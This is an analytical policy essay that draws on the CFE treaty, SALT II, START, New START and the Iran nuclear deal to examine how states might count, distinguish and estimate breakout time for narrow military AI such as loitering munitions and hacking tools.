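The Soviet Union carried out the first large evasion before the treaty was signed, by moving tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. States had to destroy only weapons they had declared inside the area at signature, so the moved weapons escaped destruction without any rule being broken. In June 1991 the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert some of them.

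The Soviet Union also claimed that weapons held by its naval infantry, coastal defence, rocket and civil defence forces did not count, and it had reassigned some army units to the navy. None of the other 21 signatories agreed. The dispute held up ratification for several months, until the Soviet Union agreed to keep its total holdings, including those of the naval and civil defence units, within the ceilings. The rocket forces got separate limits. Both sides could see the tanks and disagreed only about which ones the rule covered. The broad counting rule helped because it put the burden of proof on the state that wanted an exception.

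The flank limits became a problem after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor states divided its quotas among themselves at Tashkent in May 1992. Russia then argued that the flank limits left it too few forces in the North Caucasus, where it was soon fighting in Chechnya. The treaty's members redrew the flank zone in 1996 to exclude some Russian regions. By then, limits for two opposing alliances made little sense, since one had dissolved and several of its former members wanted to join the other.

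In 1999 the members signed an adapted treaty with limits for individual states. It also requires a host's explicit consent before another state stations weapons covered by the limits on its territory, according to the text on the website of the OSCE, a European security organisation. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. On 14 July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023), and the suspension took effect that December. Russia stopped sharing data and accepting inspectors. NATO members continued to offer Russia their data and access for its inspectors until late 2011.

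In June 2023, more than a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia gave the 150 days' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal, and it left on 7 November. NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary.

Watson (2020) blames the decline on disputes over implementation and on rules that did not keep up with military technology. The chronology points mainly to the disputes, and Russia's reason for leaving was not that inspectors could no longer count tanks. Simonet (2025) calls the treaty defunct but thinks its definitions and weapon categories could help in drafting a ceasefire in Ukraine. The treaty is weaker evidence that serious rivals will agree to such inspections, because the Soviet Union signed while it was already pulling back from eastern Europe, and neither the United States nor China is in a similar position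 today.

The treaty allowed a member to withdraw if another state built up tanks, aircraft or other listed weapons that the limits did not cover, on a scale that obviously threatened the balance of forces. A treaty on general AI could include a similar right to leave if a rival rapidly expanded its narrow military systems. That would give states some protection without capping those systems, but it would also give an excuse to any state that already wanted to leave.

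### What to count in an AI weapon

A cap on AI by number needs a unit. There are at least four candidates.

| Unit | What inspectors could check | How a state could get round the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a model | Files, if the state opens its computers | Make another copy in seconds |
| Chip | Number and type, after opening each machine | Take chips from civilian products |
| Vehicle or airframe | Number, size, weight and weapon fittings | Install better software, or arm unarmed versions |
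| Launcher | Number of launchers and of tubes on each | Reload quickly, or launch without one |

Copies are the worst unit to count. A state can easily make and delete them, and their number is a poor measure of military strength, since one copy on a server might guide many drones while a thousand copies sit unused. Counting chips, as Scher and colleagues propose for data centres, is harder in weapons, because a chip that guides a drone may be small, cheap and the same as one in a camera.

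Vehicles and launchers are easier to count because they take time to build, occupy space and are visible from outside. The CFE negotiators therefore counted rocket launchers rather than rockets, and tanks rather than shells or trained crews, although a tank is useless without both. A limit on hardware that carries AI would similarly restrict how many weapons can use the software at once, however capable the software is.

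Some uncrewed weapons arguably fall under the treaty's 1990 definitions. The definition of a combat aircraft mentions wings and weapons but not a pilot, so read literally it includes a large armed drone. A 17-tonne robotic tank with a suitable gun would also count. But a five-tonne armoured robot with a 75-millimetre gun would be too light for either category that requires a gun of that size, and if it carried no troops it would not count as a troop carrier. The drafters set the minimum weights for vehicles with people inside. Vehicles without a crew can be lighter, and a cap would give designers a reason to build them that way.

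### A counting rule for loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. With AI guidance, it can recognise the target on its own. Suppose two states want to cap the number of these weapons. All the figures here are invented.

1. **Definition.** An uncrewed aircraft counts if it weighs at least 10 kilograms without fuel or batteries and has both a sensor for finding targets and a built-in warhead or a fitting for one.
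2. **Types.** The states list existing types and exchange photographs. Every version of a listed type counts as AI-guided, whatever software it runs.
3. **Launchers.** A launcher counts as fully loaded. A truck with 12 tubes counts as 12 munitions even if the tubes are empty. Munitions outside launchers count one by one.
4. **Exemptions.** A version escapes the count only if its owner has physically altered it so that it can't carry a warhead, or can't run a vision model on board. A software lock never exempts it.
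5. **Ceiling.** Each state may hold 2,000, with no more than 1,500 outside fenced storage.

Suppose a state has 80 trucks with 12 tubes each, which count as 960 munitions. It has 500 more munitions in depots near its units and 400 in fenced storage. Its total is 1,860, of which 1,460 are outside fenced storage, so it complies. If 25 of the trucks are empty, the state actually has 1,560 munitions. The rule overstates its holdings by 300, but inspectors never have to open a tube, and the state has a reason to scrap launchers it doesn't need.

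If the state then installs software that recognises camouflaged vehicles, its count remains 1,860, because the munitions already counted as AI-guided under the second rule. Inspectors therefore need not read any code, and the state can't lower its count by claiming that a batch runs old software. However, the cap doesn't limit this kind of improvement.

Negotiators could allow for future improvements when they set the ceiling. If each side could tolerate about 1,000 hits from the other's whole stock, and one munition in four hits its target today, the ceiling could be 4,000. If negotiators expect one in two to hit by the next treaty review, the ceiling should be 2,000. The CFE members planned to review the treaty 46 months after it took effect and every five years after that, which would be slow for software. A state with worse guidance would also complain that 2,000 munitions gave it fewer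 hits than its rival. Giving that state a higher ceiling would require both sides to reveal how accurate their weapons are.

Upgrades can also turn uncounted drones into counted ones. Suppose the state has 3,000 unarmed reconnaissance drones with the same airframe. If a software update and a clip-on warhead could convert them, the state could break out of the limit in days. The fourth rule deals with this as the CFE dealt with the MT-LB. The owner might weld a fuel tank into the warhead space, and inspectors could open a panel to see it. Removing welded tanks from 3,000 aircraft would take much longer than sending an update.

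Other parts of the CFE would carry over badly:

- **Size.** Thousands of munitions could fit in one warehouse. A random sample of sites might well miss it, and inspectors couldn't leave rooms with narrow doors unchecked, since a folded munition would fit inside. They would have to see far more of a military base than CFE inspectors did.
- **Production.** The CFE exempts weapons in manufacture. That is a small loophole for tanks, which factories build slowly. A factory that makes thousands of munitions a month could keep a second arsenal on its production line, so the exemption would need its own limit.
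- **Use.** Armies reuse tanks but expend munitions. A state at war would need replacements constantly, and its declarations would tell its enemy how many it had left.
- **The weight threshold.** Without a minimum weight, inspectors would have to count small civilian quadcopters. With one, a state can build munitions of 9.9 kilograms.

The rule would therefore work much better for large munitions launched from vehicles than for small ones launched by hand. Proposals to limit the number of armed uncrewed vehicles generally face the same difficulty with small vehicles.

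### The objection that AI cannot be counted

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject this approach and call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and a treaty can cap. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They think no treaty can cap computing time, models or engineers. They also expect China to cheat while the United States complies. Instead of a treaty, they recommend denying China advanced chips.

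Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains the counting argument. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, which is mostly right about general models and explains why copies of a model are a poor unit to count.

A cap on narrow military AI could count the weapons that carry the AI instead of the AI itself. The CFE members counted vehicles but not the engines, radios or targeting computers inside them, all of which had civilian counterparts and improved every year. A loitering munition can't also do civilian work such as writing legal briefs, and inspectors could check whether a state had added 500 of them. Dodge and Hochberg accept part of this argument when they call hardware the most visible point at which states can restrict AI.

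Their own remedy, denying China advanced chips, also resembles a ceiling because it tries to limit what China may acquire to near zero, though the United States can try this without China's consent or inspections in China. They concede that some chips get past the controls, and cite fraud charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If states struggle to track servers, they will struggle more to track the small chips that guide drones, which is another reason to count airframes.

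Their charge about cheating is harder to answer. The Soviet Union exploited the CFE's gaps from the beginning, and Russia stopped complying when it no longer saw a benefit. But the other members knew about the equipment east of the Urals and the reassigned units, and they used that knowledge to win concessions. After 2007 they also knew exactly when Russian inspections stopped. States can learn from a counting treaty that a rival is preparing to leave, even if the treaty can't stop the rival.

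The reply works only for AI that needs a distinctive machine to do harm. A hacking program has no airframe to photograph or weigh, and its owner can run one copy or ten thousand on ordinary servers. Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting fails for such programs, and a cap on them would need some other measure.

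## Telling limited from permitted systems by visible features in SALT II and START

A ceiling on weapons needs a way to exclude machines that look like the counted ones but do a different job. CFE inspectors could have a vehicle's hatch opened and look for seats or an ammunition rack. SALT II had no inspectors and relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, so any distinguishing feature had to be visible from far away.

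### One airframe, several jobs

By the 1970s both countries used the same airframes for different jobs. An American B-52 could drop bombs or launch long-range cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets with a warhead. The Soviet Bison served as both a bomber and a tanker, and the Bear family included a bomber, the Tu-95, and a submarine hunter, the Tu-142. An American draft position of November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, would have let a state designate some aircraft, such as the C-5A transport, as heavy bombers so that they could carry ballistic missiles.

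SALT II set an overall ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250. Within it, a lower ceiling of 1,320 applied to launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads and to bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter from the US Congress's auditors, explains that once the Air Force converted one aircraft of a type to carry cruise missiles, every aircraft of that type counted as a carrier under the lower ceiling, unless the actual carriers had an observable difference.

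The United States had 574 heavy bombers and 1,046 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles in November 1978, according to data that the two sides agreed and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. If all the bombers had counted as carriers under that rule, the total would have been 1,620, which was 300 over the lower ceiling.

SALT II distinguished limited aircraft from permitted ones by a *functionally related observable difference*, a visible feature that shows whether an aircraft can perform a limited mission, because the mission depends on it. The treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists website lists the limited missions as those of a heavy bomber, a long-range cruise-missile carrier and a carrier of air-launched ballistic missiles. The difference had to be verifiable by satellite, and the treaty banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification.

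The text also has a weaker category, the "externally observable difference", which only has to be visible. If a state replaces an aircraft's bomb bay with a fuel tank and the change is visible from outside, the difference is functional, because the aircraft can no longer drop bombs from there. Painting the tail red would make the aircraft just as easy to identify, but it would only be an externally observable difference, because the aircraft could still drop bombs.

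SALT II sometimes accepted visible differences that were not functional. For the four bomber types it listed as current (the B-52, B-1, Tu-95 and Bison), such a difference was enough to separate cruise-missile carriers from the rest. But once a bomber had counted as a carrier, its owner could remove it from the count only by a procedure based on functional differences, a stricter test.

### Fairings, tankers and submarine hunters

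The United States marked its cruise missile carriers with "strakelets", which are fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. GAO found that on the B-52G they also housed larger air inlets, which supplied more cooling air to the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles. Leaving them off would have reduced this cooling, though GAO does not suggest that the missiles would have failed.

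On the B-52H, the strakelets were mainly a visible marker. The Air Force planned to spend $35 million putting them on all 96 aircraft of that model, but its own engineers confirmed that the H did not need them for cooling. Its larger engines already distinguished it from other B-52s, as the Soviet Union had recognised in the talks. GAO suggested that a special marking might be enough, if the aircraft needed any marking at all.

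The strakelets identified the bombers that counted as cruise missile carriers. This helps an owner prove that its other bombers are not carriers, but it does little to stop cheating, because a cheat could equip a bomber for cruise missiles and leave the strakelets off. A feature on the *permitted* aircraft is more useful if it interferes with the forbidden use, because a cheat would then have to remove it, and a satellite might detect the change.

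SALT II treated the Soviet Union's 31 Bison tankers more strictly than its Tu-142s. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give each tanker functional differences showing that it could not perform the mission of a heavy bomber. The two sides agreed that the Tu-142, in its "current configuration" for hunting submarines, was a different type from the Tu-95 and did not need to pass this test. They added that this agreement set no precedent.

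Under SALT II, an unarmed pilotless aircraft did not count as a cruise missile if its external design distinguished it from one. Neither side could convert such aircraft into long-range cruise missiles, or vice versa. Today's reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions raise the same problem of telling unarmed aircraft from weapons, but on a larger scale.

Neither country ratified SALT II, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Under its 1982 plan to fit strakelets, for example, the United States was preparing to spend money on complying with a treaty it had not ratified.

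The approach did not account for help from other aircraft. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* points out that refuelling in flight could quickly give intercontinental reach to a bomber whose own range was too short to count as strategic. An observer could measure the bomber perfectly and still get its mission wrong, because the extra range came from a tanker.

### Conversions that the other side could inspect

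START, signed in 1991, capped each side at 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. It added inspectors and required each side to exhibit its bombers so that the other could learn how the versions differed. It also had strict rules for removing aircraft from the count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that START had no procedure for eliminating a heavy bomber without a tail section, so a state could not eliminate such a bomber until the treaty's joint commission agreed on a method.

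New START, which took effect in 2011, relaxed these procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) calls the treaty's rules for conversion and elimination "far less demanding" than START's. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, and counted each bomber as one warhead. A bomber stopped counting toward either limit if its owner made it unable to use nuclear weapons.

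*After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) records that the United States converted 41 B-52Hs in this way. Thirty are in the active fleet, ten are in long-term storage and one was lost in an accident. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians removed an interconnection box and a switch that enables the weapons' codes, fitted a plate to block the switch's former location, took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires.

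None of these changes is visible from outside, but nuclear-capable aircraft have a small fin on each side of the rear fuselage that converted ones lack, as photographs in *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) show. Sources disagree about what the fins are. TWZ calls them antennas, while Army Recognition, a defence news site, calls them fairings that serve as treaty identifiers. If they are only identifiers, a B-52 could carry nuclear missiles without them. The fins help an honest owner and outside observers tell the aircraft apart, but the proof of conversion was the missing equipment inside.

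Russia did not accept that proof. In February 2018 it complained that it could not confirm the conversion of the 41 bombers or of 56 launch tubes on American submarines, four on each of 14 boats. According to the specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), the US Navy had apparently removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut, and it could undo both steps. The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

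The treaty's wording allowed both positions. The other side had to be able to "confirm the results" of a conversion, and if the procedure was ambiguous the owner had to give a demonstration, but the demonstration did not have to convince anyone. The website at first argued that Russia probably had a point and that the United States should pour concrete into the tubes. It later softened this position because the protocol offered a choice of procedures. A state could shrink the tube until no missile fitted, or it could remove a critical part such as the gas generator. A narrower tube is a functional difference in the SALT II sense, at least to an inspector looking into it, but a missing generator can be reinstalled.

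He wrote that bombers had always been tricky because their conversion is never truly irreversible. As he understood it, conversion depended largely on a socket that connects the weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft, and the absence of that equipment is harder to verify. But with bombers the two sides at least understood the risks and arguably had other ways to check a conversion, which he thought they lacked for submarines.

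Later events supported the complaint about reversibility. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) quotes an official in the B-52 programme office who called the work "relatively easy". The $4.5 million would cover about 30 aircraft, or roughly $150,000 each. In December 2024 the United States passed a law authorising the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear capability if New START lapsed. If the Air Force does so, it must start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, and the command in charge of the bombers told TWZ that it could make the whole fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it.

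This would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76, but the danger would not rise in proportion. Each bomber can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the 46 could already carry 920, and Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that the force has only about 500. For now, the supply of missiles is the limit, and restoring the wiring on another 30 bombers would not increase that supply.

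The dispute over conversion did not destroy New START. Because the conversions were reversible, Russia could raise or drop its complaint as it liked. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021, three years after the complaint. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

### Two questions to ask of any feature

These cases suggest asking whether a system could still perform the mission if its owner removed the feature the mission is supposed to need, and how long the owner would take to restore that feature.

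The B-52H's strakelets fail the first part of the test. The code switch and the gas generator pass it because the weapon does not work without them, but they do less well on the second part. No public source gives the time needed to restore a single B-52. The 2029 deadline is based on a peacetime maintenance schedule, which the Air Force usually sets two years ahead. The work would surely go faster in a crisis.

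The second part also depends on how often someone checks. A conversion that takes a month to undo is much more reassuring if inspectors come every week than if they come once a year. SALT II counted a converted bomber once it left the workshop, which is also when a satellite could first photograph it. Work on a large aircraft needs a hangar and technicians, and takes the aircraft out of service for a while.

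AI software needs none of these. A trained model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers set during training, which are only a file in memory. A drone looks the same whichever file it carries, and an update can replace the file between flights. A cap that depends on the file alone fails both parts of the test, so a designer would have to build the restriction into something harder to change.

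### Features that designers could build into AI weapons

Four kinds of feature look possible: a datalink for human approval, the sensors a mission needs, processors with limited memory or networking, and software that the owner cannot freely replace. The table splits the datalink into a weak and a strong version. The ratings are rough, untested judgments for a loitering munition.

| Built-in feature | Visibility | Link to function | Time to reverse |
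|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna for human approval | High | Weak: the weapon may attack without using it | Minutes, by software |
| Approval code needed by the firing circuit | Low: inspectors must open the weapon | Strong, if a person holds the code | Hours per weapon |
| No sensor that can find targets | Medium: visible at close range | Strong against moving targets | Hours if the mounting remains, months if the airframe has no room |
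| Processor with little memory or no networking | Low | Moderate, and weaker each year | Hours, or days if sealed in resin |
| Signed software | None from outside | Strong only if the owner lacks the key | Minutes with the key, days without |

The hardware features have some published support. Under Vaynman and Volpe's proposed AI cartel, military AI would have distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, and the limited processor is a form of distinct hardware. Signed software resembles a watermark only loosely, since it controls what a machine runs instead of labelling it. Using datalinks and sensors to tell limited systems from permitted ones, as SALT II used bomb bays, is a hypothetical extension of the treaty's method.

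A datalink antenna shows that an officer could approve an attack, but not that the weapon waits for approval, so as a treaty feature it is little better than the fin on the B-52. A stronger design would put a lock in the warhead's firing circuit that opens only when the weapon receives a code by radio. Removing the lock would mean opening every weapon. However, a state could still replace the officer with a computer that approves everything, without changing the weapon. Armed forces also have a strong reason to refuse the design, because an enemy who jams the radio would disarm every weapon in the air.

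Sensors come closest to the kind of visible difference SALT II relied on. A munition with a satellite-navigation receiver and no camera, radar or heat seeker can fly to fixed coordinates but cannot recognise a truck, however good its software. Inspectors could look for a window in the nose, and a photograph might be enough. But cameras are small and cheap, and if the mounting and wiring remain, one could be refitted quickly, as with the B-52's capped wires. An airframe with no space for a seeker would take far longer to change. This test also works only for some machines. A reconnaissance drone needs its camera to do its permitted job, so inspectors would have to check instead that it has nowhere to put a warhead.

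The submarine-detection network also depends on its sensors. No model can pick a submarine out of ocean noise without hydrophones, so they are closely tied to the network's function. Laying them takes ships and time, so a state could not quickly reverse a limit on them. But the navy hides them on the seabed, and a state could prove it was keeping to a limit only by telling its rival where they are.

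A chip with too little memory can't hold a large vision model. A model with 50 million parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 50 megabytes, so it wouldn't fit on a chip with 10 megabytes of memory. But engineers keep finding ways to get similar performance from smaller models, so a limit that works in the first year of a treaty may not work in the fifth. Leaving out the hardware that lets munitions communicate with each other would make it harder to coordinate swarms, and that limit should stay effective longer.

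The Backfire problem also arises here. A munition with a weak processor and a good radio can send its pictures to a powerful computer elsewhere and receive a target in reply. Requiring a datalink for human approval would therefore create a way around a limit on the processor. Negotiators would have to choose between the datalink requirement and the processor limit, or restrict the link to a few bytes at a time, which is enough for a code but far too little for video.

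A processor can refuse any program that lacks a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the weapon's owner holds the key, it can sign a new program in minutes, so the restriction doesn't constrain it. If the rival must sign too, every update needs the rival's consent, including urgent repairs in wartime. An air force seems unlikely to agree to that for a weapon it expects to use. A state could also add a second, undeclared processor, so inspectors would still have to look inside the weapon.

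Suppose a state has 2,000 munitions with limited processors, and replacing each circuit board takes two hours. Fifty technicians working eight-hour days could convert 200 a day and finish in ten days. If the boards were set in resin and had to go back to a factory that could process 20 a day, the job would take 100 days. Both delays are modest compared with START's requirements for a bomber, but they are much better than an overnight software update, and 100 days leaves time for several inspections.

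Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a reason to expect a longer delay in practice. It argues that AI's military effects depend more on organisations than on any individual model, and that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. A force that had always trained with human approval might need months to learn to fight without it. However, an owner can train for the prohibited mode while obeying the cap, much as the American bomber command says it kept up the training needed to make its whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable. Some autonomous weapons are also attractive because they require so little of their crews.

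On these ratings, a missing sensor with no room to add one is the best candidate, followed by a lock in the firing circuit. Inspectors would have to check either one at close range. States would mainly use such a feature to exclude some versions from a numerical count, and any version without it would count as AI-guided by default.

### Hacking tools have no such feature

Visible features are almost useless for telling limited cyber tools from permitted ones. The tools need no distinctive hardware, and a company testing its own defences may use the same code as an attacker. An attack physically requires only a connection to the target, which every office computer has. A state could show restraint by keeping its tools on isolated machines, but it could copy them to a connected machine in minutes.

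Scale is a partial exception. Running thousands of capable hacking agents at once takes many specialised chips, and MIRI's draft treaty would put large groups of chips under monitoring. The number of chips is related to function, since fewer chips mean fewer agents. But the same chips can run chatbots or weather forecasts, so counting them shows how much a state could do, not what it is doing. Verifying the actual use would require access to the work itself or some cryptographic proof of how the owner uses the chips.

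Cruise missiles posed a milder version of this problem for SALT II, because an observer could not reliably judge a missile's range from its appearance. The treaty relied instead on observing flight tests. If one missile of a type flew further than 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. Flight tests happen in the open air, but a state can rehearse a cyberattack on a private copy of the target's network, out of sight of satellites. A rival could therefore learn what the cyberattack tool does only from a test that the owner had agreed to share.

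## Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal and as a measure of latent AI capability

If a state needs ten days to refit 2,000 munitions with new circuit boards, its breakout time is ten days. Negotiators can calculate breakout time after writing a cap, to see how good the cap is. They can also choose a breakout time first and look for limits that produce it, which is roughly what American officials did before Iran and six other states concluded a nuclear deal in 2015. A State Department official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) called breakout "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks.

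For Iran, officials used "breakout time" to mean the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It did not include the time needed to build the weapon.

### How the limits became one figure

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs at a concentration of about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the concentration by spinning uranium in the form of a gas. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, puts the work for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU. That is enough to extract about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 from natural uranium. So:

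breakout time = work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

For ten years the deal let Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. The United States credited each with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, according to a later analysis from the Washington Institute. At 0.9, producing 5,000 SWU would take 5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) = 1.1 years, or about 13 months. At 1.0 it would take just under 12 months, and at Iran's own figure of 0.66 it would take 18 months.

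The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also estimates a breakout time of 12 months, but it assumes a smaller bomb that needs only 4,000 SWU and weaker centrifuges that produce 0.79 SWU each. These two differences almost cancel out, so analysts could agree on a year while disagreeing about the size of the bomb and the output of the centrifuges.

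A stock of enriched uranium shortens the time because most of the enrichment work has already been done. The Wisconsin Project calculates that if Iran started with about a tonne of gas at 3.5 per cent, it would need only 955 SWU more, and the same 5,060 centrifuges would finish in 2.9 months. The deal therefore limited the stock to 300 kilograms at 3.67 per cent. Even that amount would save two to three months, according to a rough proportional estimate using the Wisconsin Project's inputs.

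The limit on Iran's uranium stockpile determined how much enrichment work remained, and the limits on the number and type of centrifuges determined how fast Iran could do it. Because one formula covered both, negotiators could compare a concession on centrifuges with a concession on uranium. The same State Department official says in the April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper that the breakout figure also helped in "selling it politically".

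Some of the assumptions behind the estimate were generous. Iran kept about 1,000 dismantled IR-2m centrifuges, a better type than the IR-1, in storage. *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, says American officials assumed that Iran would not reinstall them in a breakout, but points out that Iran redeployed them fairly quickly after 2018. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thought it plausible that Iran could have all its dismantled machines running again within 45 days. Heinonen rates the IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them could do more work than all the permitted IR-1s. If they came back on day 45 and ran at that rating, the 13 months would shrink to about seven. They would probably run below that rating, but the difference between 13 months and seven is large. As with the B-52s that the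 United States converted under New START, the estimate depended on how soon the owner could put the missing parts back.

The permitted use of a machine can also affect breakout time. Heinonen notes that centrifuges separating xenon for medical or industrial purposes could go back to uranium fairly easily, whereas zinc or molybdenum might contaminate them and make the switch back harder. Earlier work leaves no such obstacle in a computer chip, so one that has run weather forecasts for a year can be used to train a targeting model the next day.

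### Estimates from 2015 to 2026

Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the deal and 12 months or more under it, according to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that estimates ranged from three to six months by June 2020.

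Iran then enriched some of its uranium to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. In March 2022 a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told a congressional committee that it was "about 12 days", according to the American broadcaster KEYT. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said it was one or two weeks (Anders, 2024, *Iran could be getting closer to building a nuclear weapon, US warns*). In May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency said it was "probably less than one week".

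Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. The estimates that have leaked since then measure the time to make the uranium *and* build a bomb. Anonymous sources in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* say that American intelligence put this at three to six months before the June 2025 strikes and at nine months to a year afterwards. Two months of war in 2026 did not change the assessment. Earlier breakout estimates left out the time to build the weapon, so these figures do not show that breakout time rose from one week to nine months.

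Outsiders can no longer check the inputs to the calculation either. In November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency had lost track of the stock more than a year earlier. American and Iranian officials say Iran has not resumed enrichment, but inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites to confirm it.

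### What the figure missed

The Congressional Research Service's account shows how misleading the narrow definition could be. When the talks ended in 2015, American intelligence thought that Iran would need about a year to design and build the weapon and could do this while it enriched the uranium. A bomb was therefore about a year away on either measure. In April 2022 a State Department official still estimated that building the weapon would take about a year, so the time to a bomb had hardly changed, even though the enrichment time had fallen about fiftyfold, to a week. Other officials gave shorter estimates. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon.

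The slowest step had changed. Enrichment happens in large plants that inspectors can watch. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, says that Iran could hide the later work on the weapon more easily. The deal's limits kept enrichment slow, and once it became fast, the remaining delay came from the weapon work, which inspectors were least able to see.

The calculation also covered only declared plants, although American intelligence thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. Heinonen calls this a "sneak-out" and describes a mixed version, in which Iran would make low-enriched uranium in a known plant and finish enriching it in a small hidden one. The problem continues at Isfahan, where Iran declared a new enrichment plant in June 2025 but had still not let inspectors in by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian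 enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The same month, The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) described fast construction, whose purpose is unclear, inside a mountain between two nuclear sites.

The Arms Control Association adds that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Iran's breakout time fell sharply between 2019 and 2020 without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. They would also have little reason to risk war for one untested weapon, and a larger arsenal would take longer to build. The association worries that people can use a short breakout time to argue for a military strike, which might persuade Iran that it needs the bomb.

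Some of the lost breakout time could not be recovered, because engineers keep what they have learned even after a state ships out its uranium. American officials said that even if Iran had gone back to all its limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year, since its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

### Breakout time for narrow military AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the idea of breakout to AI governance. It considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. Daley warns that inspectors might detect "breakout" only after a state has trained the model and copied it, which would give the other side "information, not a warning". He discusses frontier models and doesn't calculate a breakout time. Applying the measure to narrow military systems is a hypothetical extension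 of both his argument and the Iran deal.

It would be a mistake to copy the deal's narrow definition, since a trained model is no more a weapon than a canister of enriched uranium is. For a narrow military system:

breakout time = computing + data gathering + testing + fielding

Fielding means delivering the system to forces that can use it. The sum is correct if the steps happen one after another. If a state can do two steps at once, as with enrichment and weapon design in Iran, only the longer one counts toward the total.

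The computing step is the easiest to calculate. The assumed rate for an H100 chip is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second, after allowing for time spent waiting for data. The two training thresholds and the smallest number of chips in the table come from the MIRI draft treaty.

| Chips | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
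| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Chip speed matters as much here as the output of an IR-1 centrifuge did for Iran. Scher and colleagues say 16 chips would take two years to reach the higher threshold, which implies chips about two and a half times as fast.

On either assumption, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would take a long time to pass the higher threshold. A state could pass it faster with its declared data centres, which correspond to Iran's declared plants. They are legal and monitored, but they could do the forbidden work in three days if the state expelled the inspectors.

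The Iran deal addressed this by cutting the number of centrifuges. The same remedy fails for chips. One H100 does about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year, so a state required to stay a year away from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could own only 79 of them. A single chip would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under ten months. Iran could give up two-thirds of its centrifuges because it had little civilian use for them, but no large economy could run on 79 AI chips. A limit on chips can provide substantial warning time for very large general models, but hardly any for a drone's vision model. If that model took 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, one chip could do it in about three days.

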